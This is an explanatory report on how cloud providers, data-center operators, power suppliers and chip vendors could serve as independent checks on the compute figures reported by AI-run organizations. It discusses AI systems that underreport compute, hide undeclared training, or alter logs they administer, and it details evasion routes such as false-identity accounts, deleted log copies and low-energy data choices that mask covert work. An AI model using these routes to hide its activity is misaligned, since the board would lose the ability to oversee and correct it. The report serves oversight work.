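# Cloud and Compute Providers as Independent Record-Keepers of an AI Organization's Activity

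## The proposal, and how bank statements check a firm's own accounts

A compute provider is a company that owns or operates the hardware AI models run on and lets others use it, most often as a cloud service. To bill its customers, it has to record how much hardware each of them had and for how long. The data-center operators, electricity suppliers and chip vendors behind the service also have records of the same machines. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that regulators use such records to check what AI developers report about their own computing. The people responsible for an AI-run organization could use the same check. An AI-run organization here means a firm, agency or unit in which AI systems do most of the work and write most of the reports that humans rely on.

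Suppose an AI-run company's monthly report tells its human board that the company used 6 million chip-hours in September, with 5.5 million going to answering customers and half a million to updating an existing model. The board members did not watch the work. If they ask for evidence, they get usage logs maintained by the company's AI systems and a dashboard that draws on those logs, both of which match the report. But the cloud provider has billed the company for 7.2 million chip-hours. Until someone compares the bill with the report, the board is relying entirely on the company's own account of its computing.

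### What the figures measure

These chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of AI. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, can perform about 10^15 FLOPs a second at its peak. A chip-hour is one accelerator assigned to a customer for one hour, whether the chip is busy or idle. A provider that assigns a customer ten thousand accelerators for a 30-day month bills for 7.2 million chip-hours.

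Real jobs run well below the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a job achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large training run. If the whole bill had gone into one such run, the calculation would be:

7.2 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

That total matters under the European Union's AI Act. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on the developer. At the same utilization, the 6 million chip-hours in the company's report would give 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The provider's 7.2 million chip-hours would also fall below it if utilization were 30%.

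Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs a finished model to produce output. By a common rule of thumb for language models, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token the model handles. With 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train a model of 100 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens or have the finished model process 50 trillion, and a bill in chip-hours could be the same for both.

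Compute is worth checking because an organization needs chips for the activities a board would most want to know about, such as training a successor to its current models, running extra copies of its agents, or pursuing undeclared research. The 1.2 million chip-hours missing from the report in the example amount to nearly 1,700 accelerators assigned for the entire month.

### Why the internal records can fail together

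Auditors have long experience with human firms that misreport, but a human firm that wants to hide something usually needs several people to go along. One person approves the spending, another keeps the books and a third administers the computers, and any of them may refuse, botch the cover story or call a regulator. In an AI-run organization, the same systems may write the report, keep the logs and hold administrator credentials that let them change those logs. Even if the organization divides these jobs among several AI agents, the agents may be copies of one model, with the same blind spots and aims.

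Suppose the report, the usage log and the dashboard each have a 5% chance of being wrong in a given month. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in one month out of 8,000, and seldom by the same amount. If all three instead depend on a single source that is wrong 5% of the time, they are wrong together in one month out of 20, and they match perfectly each time. Their agreement then gives a board no more evidence than any one of them would alone.

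Under *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of public companies in the United States, auditors cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type. International standards go further if an auditor suspects that managers can override a firm's controls or that staff are colluding. The auditor may then be unable to rely on anything the firm supplies, in which case a reply from an outside party is necessary. This rule was written for human managers and employees, but it applies well to an organization whose AI systems control every internal record.

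This can happen without deceit. An AI system might write the code that counts the company's jobs, overlook a cluster that the company added mid-month, and then rely on the count when it drafts the report. The report would be sincere and match the log, but both would be short by the same amount. A board with only the company's own records could not distinguish this from concealment. An outside record would reveal the missing chip-hours in either case, and the board could then ask why they were missing.

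### How an auditor uses the bank

A firm's cash book is its own record of money received and paid. The firm's bank keeps a separate record for its own purposes, so an auditor can test the cash book by asking the bank for its figure. Auditors call this external confirmation. The international standard for it is ISA 505, which New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) issues with small changes of wording as *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011). The American counterpart is PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

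The auditor chooses which balances to test, finds someone at the bank who is likely to know them, checks the address, sends the request and receives the reply. The firm takes no part in the exchange, though a bank may want to see the firm's authorization before it answers. The request can state the firm's figure and ask whether the bank agrees, or leave the figure blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence, since a busy clerk can approve a stated figure without looking it up, but that they may also get fewer replies. A board checking the company in the example would do better to ask the provider for the number of chip-hours than to ask it to confirm 6 million.

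When the bank's figure differs from the firm's, the auditor has an exception to investigate. Many exceptions are harmless, and the XRB text mentions differences in timing, differences in measurement and clerical errors in the confirmation. If the firm's managers refuse to let the auditor write to the bank, the auditor must ask why and test whether their reasons are valid, because the refusal may be an attempt to hide evidence of fraud or error. An unreasonable refusal can affect the auditor's opinion on the accounts. By the same logic, a board should take notice if its AI-run company objects to a direct request to the provider.

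Peregrine, an American futures broker, shows how a bank confirmation can fail when the auditor lets the firm take part in it. Its head, Wasendorf, forged bank statements to hide missing customer money. According to *Release Number 6675-13* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures trading, the auditor relied on Peregrine's accounting staff to prepare the confirmation request and identify the recipient. She mailed it to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, and he sent back a form with a bank employee's forged signature. The National Futures Association, the industry's own supervisory body, also sent its forms to such a box, according to a person cited in Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*. Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012) reported that at one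 year-end the accounts held $215 million less than the forged statement showed.

The bank's records were accurate throughout the fraud. In the same Fortune article, Brian Fox credits the Association's demand for electronic confirmation directly with the bank with ending the fraud. Fox founded the company that sells this service, so his account of the cause deserves some caution, but the weakness in the paper procedure is clear without it.

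### Four conditions

The standards and the Peregrine case yield four conditions under which an outside record can check an inside one.

- The keeper of the record is separate from the organization that the record describes. The PCAOB treats evidence from a knowledgeable external source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- The keeper has its own reason to be accurate. A bank that enters too large a balance owes its customer money it never received. Auditors must also weigh what they know of a keeper's bias, incentives and pressures.
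- The organization cannot alter the record. If an intermediary carries the electronic requests and replies, and the company could override that intermediary's safeguards through ownership, contract or some other tie, the auditor should not use it.
- The record reaches the checker without passing through the organization. Peregrine failed on this condition alone, and the failure made the bank's honest books useless.

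A record-keeper may have a reason to avoid errors in only one direction. The XRB text gives the example of bank depositors whom an auditor asks to reply only if they disagree with a stated balance. They are likely to object if the balance is too low, but less likely to if it is too high. A compute provider might likewise take more care to avoid billing for too few chip-hours than for too many. Its wider interests, including keeping a large customer, are a separate and harder matter.

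The condition on delivery is easy to break by accident because so much external data now sits inside the customer's own systems. In one of PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025), a company receives a daily automated feed from its bank, converts the format and stores the result in its accounting software. Although the data came from the bank, the auditor has to test it because the company's systems have processed it. The auditor can either compare a selection of entries with the bank statements or test the company's controls over the feed. This duty is recent, as the underlying rule covers fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). A usage file that an AI-run company downloads from its provider and forwards to the board has the same problem, since it has also passed through the company's systems. Testing that company's controls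 would mean testing the systems under suspicion, so the remaining option is to compare the file with a copy obtained directly from the provider.

Direct electronic access would avoid the detour. The PCAOB already lets auditors check cash by directly accessing information that the outside source maintains, instead of sending a written request. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) counted access through web portals and software interfaces as a form of confirmation. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board is also revising the international standard, ISA 505. It discussed a first full draft in September 2026, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the first quarter of 2028.

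### The compute provider in the bank's place

AI regulation has so far lacked such confirmation. Ansari reviewed the European AI Act, Britain's voluntary arrangements and the 2023 American executive order that set reporting duties for large training runs (revoked in January 2025). Ansari found that all three relied on compute figures reported by the developers themselves, and that none had established an independent technical way to verify that those figures were right or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

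Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose compute providers as the missing intermediary and give them four roles. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they keep information on who used how much hardware. As verifiers, they check whether a customer's activities match its reports. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers that break the rules. Only record keeping and verification bear on whether an organization's reports are true.

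Heim and colleagues distinguish record keeping from verification by the effort each requires. Providers already keep usage records for billing and for managing their hardware, but verification requires them to actively use those records. In one example, a developer tells the provider that it used its computing power to train several small models, which might fall under lighter rules than one large model. The provider compares this claim with actual usage and flags any inconsistency for investigation. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as highly feasible and estimating how much computing a large job consumed as feasible. When they wrote, however, providers could not check the code or data behind a job unless they could look at the customer's material directly.

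A bank does less than this. It reports its figure, and the auditor, who works for neither the bank nor the firm's bookkeepers, compares it with the firm's accounts. This division of labor has some advantages for an AI-run organization. The provider only has to hand over a few totals and doesn't have to judge its own customer, and the board or its auditor can ask several providers the same question and add up the answers.

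Adding up matters because a record can meet all four conditions and still be incomplete. The FRC warned that a software interface may show that a figure is accurate without showing that nothing is missing. A bank confirms the accounts it holds but doesn't know about accounts the firm opened elsewhere. Ansari classes providers' billing records and usage data as monitoring that regulators could deploy now. Ansari names the same weakness as their main limitation, because each provider's data covers only its own machines and none covers hardware on the customer's premises.

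## What a cloud provider records about a customer's computing

Suppose the company in the example rents all its accelerators from one provider, so the board has no other suppliers' totals to add. Machines commonly hold eight accelerators each, so ten thousand accelerators would mean 1,250 machines for all of September. The provider creates records about these machines from the time the company requests them until the final invoice in October. It keeps some records under its own control and delivers others to storage where the company's administrators can delete them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, the three largest cloud providers, describe most of these records in their public documentation.

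### The account and the request for machines

The company needs an account before it can rent anything. According to Heim and colleagues, providers typically hold customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers, government identity documents, card or bank details and tax identifiers, as well as the IP addresses and devices people use to log in. Providers keep these records for as long as the law or their own business requires. Customers supply much of this information themselves, so one that wants to hide can give false details.

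The company then requests machines, either on a web page or, more likely in an AI-run organization, through a program that sends the request to the provider's software. The software carries out the request and logs it. AWS's logging service is called CloudTrail. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* explains that the service is on by default and that customers can search and download, but not alter, the past 90 days of management events, such as the creation, modification or deletion of a machine. Changing other CloudTrail settings doesn't affect this history, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*.

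Google Cloud keeps its equivalent entries longer, for 400 days, and the customer can't shorten that period or delete the store that holds them. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Google always logs administrative actions, even if the customer disables the logging interface. Microsoft collects Azure's activity log by default, prevents customers from changing or deleting entries, and deletes them after 90 days.

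An entry in Google's log normally includes the caller's identity and the internet address the request came from. Both are less informative if the caller is an AI system. The log identifies callers by their credentials, so an agent using an employee's credentials appears as that employee. If the agent runs on a machine rented from Google, the address is that machine's, or in some cases a placeholder. The log can show that a caller with valid credentials requested 1,250 machines at a certain time, but not that a human approved the request. Google separately logs changes made by its own systems, such as adding machines automatically when demand rises. An auditor needs those entries too, because a cluster can grow this way without anyone requesting more machines.

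Activity logs record changes, so a cluster that keeps running unchanged may not appear in recent entries. If the company had launched ten thousand accelerators on May 1 and changed nothing afterward, the launch entry would have dropped out of a 90-day history at the end of July. An auditor who looked only at that history in October might find no trace of the accelerators, even though they had been in use the whole time and the provider had billed for them every month.

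### Metering and reserved capacity

Once the provider has assigned the machines, it starts counting the time. AWS bills for rented machines by the second, with a 60-second minimum. Across the industry, Heim and colleagues found billing units from seconds to hours for machines rented on demand, and from days to months for reserved ones. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. The volume and timing of that traffic can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same job.

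A customer that needs a large cluster on a particular date will usually reserve it, after which the charge no longer depends on use. AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* gives the example of a customer that reserves 20 machines and runs 15. AWS charges for the 15 active machines and the 5 unused ones at the same rate. Its detailed usage report has separate lines for the total reserved, the machines launched and the idle capacity. AWS's Reserved Instances are discounts in return for a long commitment. The customer pays for every hour of the term whether or not a machine is running, according to AWS's *How billing works with Reserved Instances*.

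In these reports, "used" means only that the customer launched a machine, so a machine whose accelerators are idle all night still counts as used. The billed chip-hours therefore give only an upper limit on how much calculation the company did on those machines.

AWS also rents out clusters for AI work as Capacity Blocks, which a customer can pay for in one month and use in another. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, the customer pays the whole price when it reserves the block. Once the block begins, the bill lists used and unused time on separate lines, usually with no further charge apart from any operating system fee. A board that compared only dollar amounts for September would miss a block used that month but paid for in August, so it should ask for hours.

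AWS lets customers book these blocks up to eight weeks ahead, with at most 64 machines in one block and 256 across all blocks. At eight accelerators per machine, the limit is 2,048 accelerators. The company would need some other arrangement for its ten thousand, presumably a negotiated contract, and the board would need to read that contract to know what the provider had agreed to count.

### The usage report and the invoice

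The provider turns its readings into line items and then into an invoice. The most detailed version AWS gives its customers is the Cost and Usage Report. According to AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0*, the current edition has 125 possible columns and can break usage down by hour, day or month. The customer chooses the level of detail, including whether each machine gets its own line, and AWS delivers the report to the customer's own storage.

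The figures are estimates during the month. AWS updates them at least once a day, but its services report their usage at different times. It finalizes the usage charges after issuing the invoice, and may still revise the report for refunds, credits or support fees. For the company in the example, a copy missing the last day of September would be short by 240,000 chip-hours. The board should therefore wait for the final version and record its date, especially because customers can set each update to overwrite the previous one.

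Some of the information in the report comes from the customer. AWS lets customers label their machines with tags and break down the report by tag. The company could tag 5.5 million chip-hours as "customer service", and that label would appear beside AWS's count of the hours. Because the company chooses the label, it is no better evidence of what the hours were used for than the company's own monthly report.

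An accurate usage report can also cover only part of the company. AWS lets a customer group many accounts under one management account, whose report covers them all. A report created from a member account covers only that account. If an account moves to a different group, its later usage appears in the new group's reports. A board should ask the provider for the total across every account the company has, because a report from one account doesn't show how many others exist.

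Google's billing data has gaps of a different kind, because Google starts copying the data into BigQuery, its database service, only when a customer turns on the export. Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery* explains that, depending on where the customer stores the data, Google either fills in records from the start of the previous month or adds nothing from before the export was turned on. A customer that turns the export off and later back on may have no data for the time in between, according to Google Cloud's *Structure of Standard data export*.

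### The provider's originals and the customer's copies

The records divide according to who controls them.

| Record | Who controls it | Retention | Can the customer's administrator remove or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS event history | Provider | 90 days | No |
| Google Cloud administrative and system logs | Provider | 400 days | No |
| Microsoft Azure activity log | Provider | 90 days | No |
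| AWS trail (a continuing copy of the activity log) | Customer | Customer's choice | Yes |
| AWS Cost and Usage Report | Customer | Customer's choice | Yes |
| Google Cloud billing export | Customer | Customer's choice | Yes |

Only the provider's original records can serve the same purpose as a bank statement, because the customer can't alter them, but an auditor has to get them directly from the provider. The same applies to usage data. Deleting a usage report from the company's storage doesn't erase the billing records AWS used to produce it, and an auditor can ask AWS for the figures again.

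AWS offers a partial remedy for copies of the activity log. A customer can set up a trail, which delivers log files to its own storage every few minutes, and can turn on a check for tampering. *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that AWS calculates a hash for each log file, a short string that would almost certainly change if the file did. Every hour, AWS delivers a digest file that lists the hashes of that hour's logs and is signed with a private key. Each digest also contains the previous digest's signature, which links them in a chain. Anyone with AWS's public key can check the files, and AWS (2026) provides a command that detects changed or deleted logs and digests.

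An auditor who receives such a log from the company can be confident that nobody has edited it since AWS delivered it, which an ordinary download doesn't guarantee. But the log may be incomplete, because the company decides whether the trail covers one region or all of them and which kinds of events it includes. The company can also delete both the logs and the digests, since they are in the same storage. Validation would reveal the deletion but not restore the contents. The company can also turn validation off, though AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* describes it as on by default for new trails created in the web console. The signatures don't protect the usage report, which is where the chip-hours are recorded.

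If the company stopped the trail, AWS's own event history would keep recording, and the instruction to stop should appear there for the next 90 days.

A board can do better by controlling the right credentials. When a customer uses its management account to set up a trail for all its accounts, member accounts can see the trail but can't modify or delete it. If board members or their auditor held the management account and the AI systems worked only in member accounts, those systems couldn't switch off the log. On Google Cloud, an auditor can have a role that only permits reading the administrative logs. The company's administrator grants that role and can revoke it, but Google records permission changes in the same undeletable log. A customer can also lock a log store permanently so that nobody on the customer's side can delete it.

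All of this depends on humans holding the top-level account. In an organization that has handed administration to AI systems, an agent may well hold it already.

### What a customer could falsify

Heim and colleagues sort the data available to providers into five classes and judge how far a customer could defeat each one.

| Class of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | How a customer might defeat it |
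|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Supply false details, which is possible for much of this data |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes | Change how the job runs, probably making it slower |
| Node (a single machine) | Activity of accelerator cores, use of memory bandwidth | Some do | Change how the job runs, probably making it slower |
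| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable, as providers typically can't inspect it |

The judgment on billing data matters most for checking a compute report, and it is plausible. The provider assigns the machines and does its own counting, so the customer has nothing to edit. Cluster and node data can mislead even when they are accurate. A customer can't rewrite a power reading, but it can run a job in an unusual way so that the reading leads to the wrong conclusion. This wouldn't help a company that only wanted to hide how much computing it used, because the provider would still bill it for the same machines or more.

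Customer data is the weak class of record, and errors in it can make billing totals wrong. If the company opened a second account under a false identity, the provider would measure that account's chip-hours correctly but attribute them to someone else. The company's recorded total would then be too low.

These ratings come from providers' privacy policies, public information and conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. Heim and colleagues did not report any attempts to falsify the records. An AI system with administrator credentials could look for weaknesses much more persistently than an ordinary customer.

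### Bare-metal machines and managed AI services

How much a provider can observe also depends on what it sells. In an ordinary rental, the customer's software runs on top of a hypervisor, the provider's program for dividing and supervising a physical machine. A customer that rents bare metal gets the whole machine without a hypervisor, so the provider loses a convenient place to measure chip activity. The provider still knows which machines it handed over and for how long, so its billing records are just as good. Heim and colleagues also list power consumption and traffic between machines as measurements that don't require privileged access to the customer's machine.

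With a managed AI service, the provider runs the model, and the customer sends it text and usually pays by the token. The provider knows which model the customer used and how many tokens it processed, and learns more about the use from this than it would from chip-hours. But it assigns the customer no accelerators, so it has no chip-hour figure to compare with the company's report. Converting tokens into operations requires knowing the model's size, which many developers keep secret. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, though they note that the same oversight roles could extend to these services.

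This gap is especially serious for AI-run organizations. If an organization's agents run on another company's model, the token bill may be the only outside record of how much they worked. Some developers also charge for reasoning tokens that they don't show the customer in full. The organization can't count these tokens from the text it receives, so neither it nor its board can easily check the bill.

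### How accurate the meter is

Ansari rates billing records as deployable now, but that rating requires only that working prototypes or production systems exist, so it isn't evidence of the records' error rate. Ansari also observes that nobody has tested how accurate and complete cloud providers' reporting is when customers are trying to defeat it.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that no major provider had published its exact procedure for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. They reasoned that every provider must nonetheless have internal controls that record this information accurately. AWS still seems not to publish its exact procedure. Its current billing guides explain the billing increments, the minimum charge and the lines in the report, but not how the meter detects that a machine has started, what happens when a reading goes missing, or how often AWS finds mistakes.

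The published rules do let an auditor rule out some explanations for a discrepancy. Because of AWS's 60-second minimum, a machine that runs for one second costs as much as one that runs for a minute. On a machine with eight accelerators, the minimum adds at most about 0.13 chip-hours per launch. The company would have to launch and immediately shut down about nine million machines for rounding to explain the 1.2 million chip-hours missing from its report.

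An auditor can also check the meter against the provider's activity log. If the log shows the company launching 1,250 machines at the start of September and deleting them 30 days later, the bill should show 900,000 machine-hours, or 7.2 million chip-hours. A mismatch would point to a fault in one record or the other. But the records could agree and both be wrong, because the same provider runs both systems and an error in its list of who has which machines could affect both. For example, machines wrongly listed as unassigned would be missing from both the log and the bill, although they would still draw electricity.

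## What data-center operators, electricity suppliers and chip vendors record

A machine that the provider wrongly lists as unassigned still takes up rack space, draws power and carries serial numbers. The data-center operator, the site's electricity supplier and the chip vendor keep their own records of these things. None of them bills by the chip-hour, so a board has to convert their figures before comparing them with a report.

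### The data-center operator

Some cloud providers own the buildings their machines run in. Others use colocation, which means they put their own servers in a data-center operator's building and rent space, power, cooling and security there. The operator typically charges for the power a tenant reserves or uses, so it meters each tenant's supply. It also knows how many racks the tenant fills, which network lines connect them, and who entered the building each day.

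For a large cluster, these records are detailed enough to check a machine count. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, the 1,250 machines in the example would draw about 14 megawatts at full load. At four machines per rack, they would fill 313 racks. The 1.2 million chip-hours missing from the company's report would correspond to about 52 racks and 2.3 megawatts, and an operator could hardly overlook that much equipment and power. The visit log would also show the crew that installed the racks before the machines started running.

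The operator's tenant, however, is the cloud provider, not the AI-run company. The provider may serve several customers from the same hall and may move a customer's work to another building. The operator's records can therefore show whether the provider has left machines off its list, but seldom which customer used them. They would provide a direct check on the company only if it used a whole hall or placed its own servers there. If the provider owns the building, the same firm produces both the rack count and the bill, so the count is not an independent check on the bill.

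Operators usually know nothing about the software their tenants run, and many had little reason to ask about the chips either. According to a legal advisory on Mondaq, this is changing because United States export controls apply to the chips themselves, so an operator may be liable for restricted chips in its building even if a tenant's subtenant brought them in. Most of these controls impose liability regardless of what the operator knew, with civil penalties of up to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. The advisory tells operators to find out which GPUs they house, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. An operator that follows this advice has its own reason to keep an accurate list, but it will probably have to take the tenant's word about the purpose.

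### The electricity supplier

The electricity supplier's meter is normally where the site connects to the grid. An AI-run company renting machines inside has no control over the meter, so the supplier's record is one of the hardest for the company to falsify. It is also one of the least detailed, because the meter measures the load of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and every tenant's servers. If cooling and other equipment add 20% to what the computers use, a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts will take 120 from the grid. A checker would need the operator's internal meters to separate the computers' use from the rest.

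The electricity supplier also has no record of power generated on site. An owner with gas turbines could add thousands of accelerators without changing the grid bill, although the gas company would have its own records.

Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for detecting AI computing on a coarse scale. Climate simulations and financial models can also keep a large site running at high power for weeks, so identifying AI work specifically would require other signals as well, which Ansari expects to be feasible in the near term. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test for AI training would raise a false alarm, and thinks regulators need such figures before they base decisions on the test. The pattern of the load over time might help identify the job, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests that idea only on synthetic data.

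### From megawatts to chips

To turn a power reading into a number of accelerators, a checker divides it by the power each one needs. The 1.4 kilowatts used here is an assumption for an H100 at full load. Roughly half goes to the chip itself, and the rest is its share of the server and network. For a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 71,000 chips

Suppose the meter reads 1% low. The error is equivalent to about 700 chips. The H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations a second, which the earlier examples rounded to 10^15. At 40% utilization for 90 days, those chips could perform:

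714 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a fifth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same chips would need more than 13 months to reach it, so a 1% meter error couldn't hide a training run of that size within a quarter.

The assumed power per chip is less reliable than the meter. To reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 3,250 H100s, or 4.6% of the chips at this site. If each chip drew 1.34 kilowatts instead of the assumed 1.4, the same 100 megawatts would power about 3,200 more chips than the checker calculated, which could conceal nearly all of such a run. Idle chips add to the uncertainty. They draw much less power than busy ones, so a site with a load of 100 megawatts may contain well over 71,000 chips.

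Small jobs don't show up in the electricity use of a site this large. Ansari cites an estimate that training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The computers at the example site use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so BLOOM would have accounted for 0.15% of that.

### How much hidden computing a power meter can rule out

Even a perfect electricity meter on a known set of chips can't show exactly how much computation they did, because the energy needed for one operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much undeclared work an operator could add on an Nvidia A100, the accelerator that preceded the H100, without making the electricity reading look suspicious. In the paper's scenario, the operator declares one job and secretly runs another on the same chip. The checker has a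 meter that the operator can't tamper with, and has confirmed by other means that the declared job ran in the declared number format.

The power a chip draws depends on three quantities:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The checker knows only the total energy used, and the operator can change the energy per operation in several ways. In tests on the A100, operations on 32-bit floating-point numbers used 13.5 times as much energy as those on 8-bit integers, the format that used the least. The values being multiplied changed the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two, with zeros using the least. The data's location in the chip's memory changed it by only 4%, though Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect for jobs that move a lot of data. They did not vary the supply voltage, but estimate from physics that it could contribute a factor of about 1.5.

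These variations make cheating possible. Suppose the declared job uses 16-bit numbers. Each operation may use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the data. The operator chooses data that needs only 1.10, but the checker has to accept that the declared job alone could have used 2.19. The operator can use the difference to run hidden 8-bit operations, which take 0.51 picojoules each.

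The hidden work has to fit within the spare energy and also within the time the declared job leaves free. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job takes up. As a fraction of the same capacity, the limits on hidden work are:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

The 0.26 allows for overhead. An A100 with no job running drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, and the operator can exploit this range as well as the meter's tolerance. The 2 in the time limit is there because the A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones. The smaller limit applies, so the operator can hide the most when the two are equal, at h = 0.42, where both are 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format.

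This ceiling assumes that every condition favors the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues also tested the trick on a real A100, comparing honest runs with cheating runs that used the same total energy. The cheating runs hid work worth between 0.19 and 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too high for a power reading alone to confirm how much computing took place.

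The bound becomes much tighter if the checker can re-run the declared job, with the same data, on its own hardware. The checker then knows how much energy the job should have used, and the operator can no longer claim that low-energy work needed a lot of energy. The spread of 1.09 picojoules shrinks to the difference between the two sets of hardware. Measurements on several A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed a remaining gap of 0.05 picojoules. Replacing 1.09 with 0.05 in the energy limit lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34, most of which comes from uncertainty about overhead.

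This improvement depends on knowing the clock speed at which the operator ran the job. Voltage rises and falls with clock speed, so the same operations can use more or less energy. If the checker can't observe the clock speed, the bound stays near 1 and re-running the job achieves almost nothing. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no method for observing the clock speed is ready to deploy. Re-running also requires the customer's code and data, which cloud providers typically can't inspect.

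The bound drops again, from 0.34 to 0.071, if the hidden work is assumed to consist of realistic language-model calculations instead of multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. Ruling out overhead readings from a cold chip lowers it to 0.059. A board worried about secret training might instead assume that the hidden job uses 16-bit numbers, as large training runs very likely would. The bound is then 0.66, or 0.23 if the declared job is re-run.

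In the running example, the missing 1.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilization would amount to about 6.7% of what ten thousand chips could do in a month. If the results for one chip held for the whole cluster, only the strictest set of assumptions would guarantee that the meter exposed the gap, and then only barely, whereas the provider's bill exposes it by subtraction. It is also unclear whether the results would hold, because Kimpson and colleagues tested one model of chip, read its energy use from a counter on the chip instead of an external meter, and left the calculation for a whole facility as an open problem. Power records are more useful for finding busy machines that the provider has left off its list than for measuring what the listed machines did.

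### The chip vendor's sales and service records

A vendor knows which chips it made, their serial numbers and the company it sold them to. When a chip comes back for repair, the vendor also learns who has it then. Downloads of drivers and other software may reveal an account and an internet address, but they are weaker evidence, because a customer can download a file once and copy it to thousands of machines.

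If the vendor listed the serial numbers of the chips it had sold to a cloud provider, an auditor could compare them with the provider's inventory. A chip on the vendor's list but missing from the inventory would need an explanation, such as a resale, a failure or a spare in storage. This comparison would test the inventory without relying on the provider's metering system.

Sales records become less reliable each time a chip changes hands. Chips often reach their users through server makers and resellers, so the vendor's customer may not be the owner. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* described a case in December 2026. Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips had reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia late the previous year. Gigabyte could identify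 its buyer, but its shipping record alone would still have shown the servers in Malaysia.

Some buyers make sure the records end there. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that smugglers often import chips legally through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain as many as 10,000 GPUs, the size of the cluster in the example.

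### What Nvidia's monitoring software sends

Nvidia can also receive readings from chips after they are sold, if the owner or user installs its monitoring software. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It has since released the software, called Fleet Intelligence, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants.

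The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent reads power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and network activity, and sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It can't change the machine's settings. The customer sees the whole fleet on a dashboard, which lists the chips' serial numbers and the time each machine last contacted the service.

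Accounts conflict on how much Nvidia itself learns. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't find smuggled chips by itself. But Nvidia says the agent streams readings to its managed service, and it plans to collect anonymous information about faults across all customers. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia stores each customer's data without examining it. An auditor should ask Nvidia who can read the data before treating it as an outside record.

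On newer chips, the service also checks that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The chip signs measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. The check runs daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence offers it for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the H100, from the earlier Hopper generation. The check covers only the chip's identity and configuration, not the utilization figures. Those come through software on a machine the customer may control, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that the tamper-resistant equipment needed to trust such readings doesn't yet exist.

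A signed inventory report is the closest thing to a bank statement. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that a customer can download a list of its machines with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature reveals any later editing, as similar signatures do for AWS's activity logs.

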